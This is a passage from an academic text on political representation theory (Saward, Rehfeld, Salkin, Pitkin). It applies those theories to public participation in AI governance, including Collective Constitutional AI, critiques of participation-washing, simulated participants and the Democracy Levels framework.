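Not all later constructivists accept the separation. Wolkenstein and Wratil (2025), in *Political Representation as Communicative Practice*, define representation as a relationship that arises when citizens approve of what politicians communicate to them. On that definition, Libya's delegate might represent only the Libyans who approved of him. The definition suits their aim of explaining how citizens feel about politicians, but it doesn't explain why the WTO would hold all of Libya to an agreement he signed.

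### The Red Cross and prisoners of war

Saward and Rehfeld both give an audience the central role, but they would treat the same case differently. Suppose a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross interviews prisoners of war without witnesses, as the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 allows, and then complains to the camp authorities about the food.

On Rehfeld's theory, the representative's function here is to raise complaints with the captors, so the captors are the relevant audience. If they accept the delegate under the Convention as speaking for the prisoners, the delegate represents them, even if no prisoner asked for this. If the captors refuse, the Red Cross does not represent the prisoners in that camp, however much it does for them. It is uncomfortable that captors should decide who represents their captives, but they often do. Under the Convention, prisoners in camps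 without officers elect representatives by secret ballot, but even these representatives cannot start work until the captors approve them.

Saward would examine the Red Cross's claim that its delegate stands for prisoners who need food, medicine and letters from home. The actual prisoners may also want to escape or to see their side win, and a neutral organisation has good reason to leave those wishes out of its claim. Saward would also ask whether the prisoners accept the claim. They have little chance to dispute it in public, though they have some chance in the private interviews. So the claim could lack democratic legitimacy even if the captors have fully accepted it.

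Rehfeld's theory is better for identifying whom a given audience will accept as a representative, while Saward's helps more in examining how that person portrays the absent people they claim to represent.

### Spokespersons who did not volunteer

Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, argues that Saward and Rehfeld both pay too much attention to people who choose to represent others. In December 1955, during the Montgomery bus boycott, the mayor asked a delegation of Black residents who their spokesman was. Everyone looked at Martin Luther King, and the mayor told him to make his statement. King later wrote that he had neither started the protest nor suggested it. According to Salkin, he became an informal representative through "audience uptake", meaning that an audience sincerely took him to speak for others.

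King was willing once others had called on him, but uptake doesn't require willingness. Salkin imagines Ambor, one of the few Black students at an elite American university. When a seminar turns to growing up Black in the United States, her 14 white classmates all look at her, though they know that she grew up in Jamaica and came to America only recently. Salkin says that they have made a bad mistake, but that Ambor is now a representative *for them* anyway, because whatever she says will affect how they see Black American students. That power gives her some duties to those students, although she asked for neither the power nor the duties.

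Uptake must be sincere, however. During the boycott the mayor also announced a settlement with three little-known Black ministers, as though they spoke for the community. He knew they did not, so he was only trying to get others to take them as representatives, without doing so himself.

Salkin's disagreement with Saward is smaller than it first appears. Saward separates the maker of a claim from its subject, so his scheme can describe Ambor as the subject of a claim that her classmates make. Salkin concedes that both Saward's and Rehfeld's theories could perhaps accommodate such cases. He differs more clearly from Rehfeld over mistakes. An audience that applies a rule can apply it wrongly, which suggests that someone might be a representative even though the audience fails to recognise them. For Salkin, someone is an informal representative only if somebody recognises them as one.

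### Collective Constitutional AI as a representative claim

Huang and colleagues do not analyse Collective Constitutional AI in these terms, so the following table gives one possible interpretation of the roles.

| Saward's role | The MP | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The MP | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project |
| Subject | The MP | The 1,002 participants, and the 75 principles drawn from their votes |
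| Object | The constituency as she portrays it | An American public that broadly agrees on how a chatbot should behave |
| Referent | The constituency itself | Everyone who lives in the United States |
| Audience | Her constituents | AI developers, researchers and policymakers |

The last row shows the most important difference. The MP makes her claim to the people she claims to represent, who can vote her out. The organisers described the exercise in a blog post, a research paper and a policy memo, which were read mostly by professionals. Most Americans never heard that anyone had consulted "the public", so they could not accept or dispute the claim. Under Saward's test, the claim's democratic legitimacy remains unproven. The participants were better placed to respond, though they never voted on the finished text.

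The claim is also cautious, except that Huang and colleagues call the result the "public" constitution, which suggests more than they would assert. Saward expects people to make new or controversial claims openly. This claim was new, but the organisers conveyed much of it through a label.

Fossen distinguishes portraying the public from acting for it, and the exercise did both. It portrayed the public as more united than it was in the votes, because the scoring rule favoured consensus. It was mostly the organisers who acted for the public.

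Rehfeld's first step is to identify the function, which here was to supply principles for training an experimental model. The relevant audience was therefore the team that trained it. Its rule of recognition, reconstructed from the published method, was roughly that a statement counts as the public's if it clears the cut-off in the screened sample. By that rule, the principles represented the American public for this one purpose. But the team designed the rule, applied it and accepted the result, so its recognition is not evidence that anyone else would agree. A legislator who wanted to know what Americans think about AI would be a different audience, and might well insist on a sample that was balanced by race and included people who had never read about chatbots.

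The participants come close to being what Salkin calls unwitting representatives, since the organisers used their personal opinions as a stand-in for other people's. Each participant had about a thousandth of the votes, so it would be unreasonable to expect much of any one of them, and any serious duties to the wider public fall on the organisers.

An American who heard of the exercise could raise either of two objections that Fossen describes. Someone whom the screening form had turned away could say "I'm not one of you", while someone who puts individual liberty above collective welfare could say "that's not who we are", since a statement of that view was among those that missed the cut-off.

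## Critiques of participation in AI and their relation to representation theory

Both of those objections are about whom the participants spoke for, but critics of participation in AI usually start by objecting that companies gain a great deal from the people they involve and give them little in return. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of participation-washing, which means presenting a process as participatory when it exploits participants or gives them little influence. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, were more hopeful about participation, but argued that it cannot replace democratic institutions.

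### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane and colleagues point out that machine learning already depends on rarely acknowledged participation, which they call "participation as work". Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset that helped launch modern image recognition, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform labelled them. Anyone who picks out the traffic lights to get past a reCAPTCHA test is labelling data too. Mechanical Turk workers receive some pay, but much of this labour is done without consent or payment.

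Participation as consultation is short-term and common in urban planning. An architect might hold a workshop for residents before settling the design of a housing estate. But if the city requires a workshop before granting a permit, the developer may hold one just to get the permit and then ignore what the residents said.

Participation as justice means a long partnership in which designers work with a community rather than for it. Sloane and colleagues also include resistance, such as the successful fight by tenants of Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn against their landlord's plan for facial recognition. This is a broad use of the word "participation", since the tenants' main contribution was to stop the system, but it shows how much the right to refuse matters to these critics.

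They mainly argue that participation conflicts with scale. Software companies make money by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, but participants' knowledge is tied to their own circumstances. If a company designs a scheduling tool with the nurses of one hospital and then sells it to two hundred others, the first nurses' advice will fit the other hospitals less well, and consulting every new group of nurses would bring back the costs the company hoped to avoid. So companies tend to consult early and then stop, which leaves later users to put up with the errors. The argument is strongest for products that depend on local routines, and weaker for rules that people in most places would accept, such as that a chatbot shouldn't help with fraud.

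Sloane and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Companies should recognise participation as work, which means asking for consent, offering a way to opt out and paying those who take part. For example, websites could offer an alternative to reCAPTCHA.
- Organisers should design each consultation for its specific context and document it, so that others can learn from it.
- Participation as justice must be genuine and long-term, with money set aside for it.

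They also propose a searchable database of failed participation projects from many fields. The last of the three recommendations is hard to reconcile with their view that designing genuinely just machine learning products under capitalism "appears impossible". If they are right, a company can't fully follow that recommendation, however sincere its staff are.

### Three purposes and three cases

Birhane and colleagues wrote partly from inside the industry. Six of the seven worked at Google or DeepMind, and Abeba Birhane did the research as a DeepMind intern. They sort participation by purpose into three categories, which they stress overlap. Participation for algorithmic performance improvement makes a dataset or model better, usually through small tasks the developer defines. In participation for process improvement, people help shape a product, for instance in focus groups, but can't question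 whether it should exist. Participation for collective exploration starts from a community's own needs, and the community may decide it doesn't want the product at all.

Their example of participation that improves performance is the Data Cards Playbook, a three-part set of activities and templates for documenting datasets. The playbook gives people clear roles, and better documentation is useful. But participants have little or no say over what a dataset is for, and a well-documented dataset can still help train a system that targets refugees.

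Masakhane, an online community working on African languages, gave its members much more control. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part, without entry requirements or fixed roles, and they voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 machine translation benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Birhane and colleagues see it as a weakness that a company with far more computing power could build profitable products on this work and give nothing back.

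Māori speakers in New Zealand guarded against that. Over 10 days in 2018, as part of the Te Hiku project, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, enough to build speech recognition. They refused to let companies have the recordings and adopted data sovereignty protocols. Under these protocols, any technology built from the data must primarily benefit Māori, and Māori should build it. Both language projects gave participants influence over the research, but only Te Hiku kept control of what the research produced.

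### Participation and democratic politics

Birhane and colleagues place these cases in a longer history. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs, which gave colonial rule an appearance of participation. In 1969, the American planning scholar Sherry Arnstein published her ladder of citizen participation, whose eight rungs rise from manipulation to citizen control according to how much power citizens have over the result. Without a redistribution of power, she wrote, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and it lets those in charge claim that they considered every side.

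AI projects can go wrong in the same way, and Birhane and colleagues identify several other limits of participation. A person can be included in a group without participating, since they may never vote or speak. Invitations tend to miss the worst-off, who may lack the time, literacy or right contacts. Some benefits, such as a sense of empowerment, are real but hard to measure, so a cost-benefit analysis can make good participation look wasteful.

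The most important limit Birhane and colleagues describe is that participatory activities convened by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics", particularly on matters of major public concern or where the law uses force. Citizens of a democracy have a right to shape the rules they live under, decision-makers are accountable to them, and authority ultimately rests with them. People who join a company's exercise have no such standing, because they are there at the company's invitation. If a company asks a panel of residents whether the police should use its facial recognition system and the panel says yes, the company has learned something about local opinion, but the police have gained no authority to use the system. Only a body that answers to all the residents, such as an elected council, could give them that authority.

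This seems right for policing, but it gives less guidance on how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion. Legislatures may never settle how it should answer, so the company will decide, with or without public input.

### Influence and parallels

The argument resembles Pitkin's account because it depends on authorisation and accountability, but nothing in the references suggests that it came from her. Birhane and colleagues don't cite Pitkin, Mansbridge, Saward or Rehfeld. Nor do Sloane and colleagues in the 2020 version of their paper, which they published again in 2022. Both papers draw instead on participatory design, which began in the 1970s when Scandinavian workers helped design the technology they used at work. They also draw on criticism of international development, where agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Birhane and colleagues' source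 on democratic legitimacy is an article on justice and AI by Iason Gabriel, a co-author of their paper.

Some critiques of participation in AI cite work close to representation theory. Sloane and colleagues cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe on the value of disagreement. Birhane and colleagues cite Gayatri Spivak's essay *Can the Subaltern Speak?* when they discuss who gets left out. Spivak distinguishes speaking for people from portraying them, much as Fossen later did, but Birhane and colleagues don't use the distinction. They write of participants who are "included as representatives of a community to which they belong", but don't explain what, besides belonging, makes someone a representative. Pitkin would say that belonging to a community gives someone, at most, a resemblance to its members.

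Chasalow and Levy, who apply Pitkin's scheme to samples and cite Sloane and colleagues, explicitly connect representativeness with participation-washing. They base the connection on the authority of the word "representative", which sounds both scientific and democratic. In the 1930s and 1940s, the pollster George Gallup promoted his surveys as "sampling referenda" that restored the voice of the common man, though they also served businesses, newspapers and political parties. A company that calls its panel representative can also benefit from the word, even if the panel has no power. Arguments about how representative the panel is may also distract people from asking whether anyone should deploy the technology at all.

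Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, cite all four theorists. They discuss tools that turn many people's opinions into a statement of what the group thinks, from Polis to language models that write summaries. They argue that no such tool can discover the will of the people, because no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. One of their examples has seven voters and three options:

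| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 1 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the group wants *a*. But if each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one, *b* wins by nine points to eight. Both rules are defensible, yet they produce different winners from the same preferences.

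Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI summaries may inform and put pressure on decision-makers but must not bind them. The voting example alone can't establish this, because elections also depend on a counting rule and their results bind everyone. They give three stronger reasons for treating a language model differently from a vote. Nobody can see how a model weighed ten thousand comments, whereas anyone can understand how officials count ballots. Nobody can hold the model to account for its summary. And people who obey a machine because they believe it is wiser than they are no longer have grounds to contest its decisions. The first reason has much less force against the scoring rule in Collective Constitutional AI, which anyone with the data can check.

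The four theorists are secondary in these critiques. For example, Revel and Pénigaud cite Saward's point that elections are not the only form of representation, but they rely more on Bernard Manin, who holds that representative government preserves a gap between the people and those who govern them. In Revel and Pénigaud's reading, this gap lets the people object to anything done in their name.

### Who may refuse for whom

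The critiques cover what was at stake in the Māori case: many hours of work, a dataset with commercial value and the right to say no. Pitkin's categories have no obvious place for these, because voters don't normally supply the material for a product that someone else sells. A panel could match the population perfectly and answer to it even if its members were unpaid and a company owned everything they produced.

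The theories raise the question of whether participants in a community project can act for members of the community outside it, which Birhane and colleagues largely pass over. For example, a Māori speaker outside the project might want a large company to build a speech tool as soon as possible, and it is unclear whether the people who refused to share the recordings also refused for her. Saward would ask whether Māori speakers accept the project's claim to act for them. Rehfeld would ask whose recognition matters here and what rule those people use to recognize a representative. The same problem arises with Masakhane, whose volunteers are at most surrogates for the millions of speakers who never joined. Companies might treat consulting the volunteers as a substitute for hearing from anyone else, which is the silencing that Saward describes. This doesn't mean that either community was wrong,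 but saying "the community decided" is itself making a representative claim.

### AI models in place of participants

Some researchers and companies now propose replacing human participants with AI models. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 such proposals, 13 in research papers and reports and three in commercial products. The promised benefits were more speed or scale (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), more demographic diversity (eight) and protection of participants from harm (six). One of the papers put the cost at about a thirtieth of Mechanical Turk's.

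Agnew and colleagues object to simulated participants partly on practical grounds, since models invent facts, reflect the attitudes of the time they were trained and handle minority opinions poorly. They accept that better technology may solve these problems. Their deeper objection combines Arnstein's demand for power with Pitkin's definition of representation, which they quote. A human participant can withhold data, walk out or complain to a newspaper, while a simulated one can do none of these things on anyone's behalf. Simulating a marginalised group to make a dataset more diverse therefore takes away the little power its members would have gained by taking part. Mark Díaz and Shakir Mohamed, two of Birhane's co-authors, also worked on this paper, so some of the critics went on to use Pitkin themselves.

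The practical objections have already weakened somewhat. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests "digital twins", models that predict what a particular citizen would choose. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers compared random pairs drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on part of these data and had them predict the rest. The models predicted better than a rule that assumes people always favour the proposals of the candidate on their own side. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

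A model, like the solicitor who ignores the client's letters, can get the right result without being responsive in Pitkin's sense. However, a twin that a citizen has chosen and can correct or switch off would be quite different from the simulated participants that Agnew and colleagues criticise. It would have something like the authorisation of a proxy at a residents' meeting. The Brazilian study tested only the predictions, using data from an earlier project, so it doesn't show whether people would supervise their twins or simply let them vote.

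### Authority by degrees

One reply to Birhane and colleagues is that a public process can gain real authority gradually, even inside a company. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework called the Democracy Levels, partly inspired by Arnstein's ladder and the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The framework measures how much power over a decision has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

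| Level | Role of the democratic process | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A public panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's rules take effect if they are feasible, and the company has no veto |
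| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition arises, such as the release of a new model |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1 and note that Anthropic has since used one of its clauses to train a deployed model. They think the same process could have reached L3 with a prior commitment to adopt the results.

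A process with more power isn't always more representative. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 because it regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they remain at L1 because they only inform the company. For this reason, the framework also assesses the quality of the process, the company's ability to bind itself and the public's trust. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding decision may be worse than mere advice.

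Ovadya and colleagues answer the objection that governments should simply regulate AI by arguing that regulation is necessary but insufficient. Companies can act faster, AI crosses borders and some governments are themselves undemocratic. Regulators can also use the framework. Revel is also a co-author of this work, which is consistent with her other argument because a binding decision by people who have deliberated differs from a binding summary by a machine.

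The reply rebuts the charge that participants never have any power. At L3, a company has in effect announced in advance whose decision it will recognise, and can't change its mind if it dislikes the result. But the reply only partly answers Birhane and colleagues, because a company can hand over only the power it already has, and the public never authorised it to hold that power. For example, if a panel of Americans wrote binding rules for a chatbot, a user in Kenya would be no better represented than before.

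Most current exercises seem to be near the bottom of the scale. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI, Engaged California, and a forum in which several companies ask people around the world how to design AI. Rose, who helped to build Meta's programme with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes such efforts as channelling public input into policy, which would put them at L1. He also suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from input to oversight. But one reason he gives for involving the public is that it will "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". This resembles the development projects that Sloane and colleagues discuss, where the purpose of participation was to get people to accept the scheme.

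Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, argue that short-lived panels of randomly chosen citizens can sometimes supplement ordinary political competition but cannot replace it. Such panels treat politics as a calm discussion among people with no stake in the result, and leave out the parties, movements and associations through which people pursue their interests. Farrell and Han prefer the way the United States developed its algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but had to make room for patients and donor families with different ideas of fairness. It took them a decade to reach a rough consensus. Few AI companies would wait that long, though a process at L4 would bring the public back for each new model. But if the organisers drew a new random panel each time, its members would not have the years of dealing with one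 another that made the kidney compromise possible.
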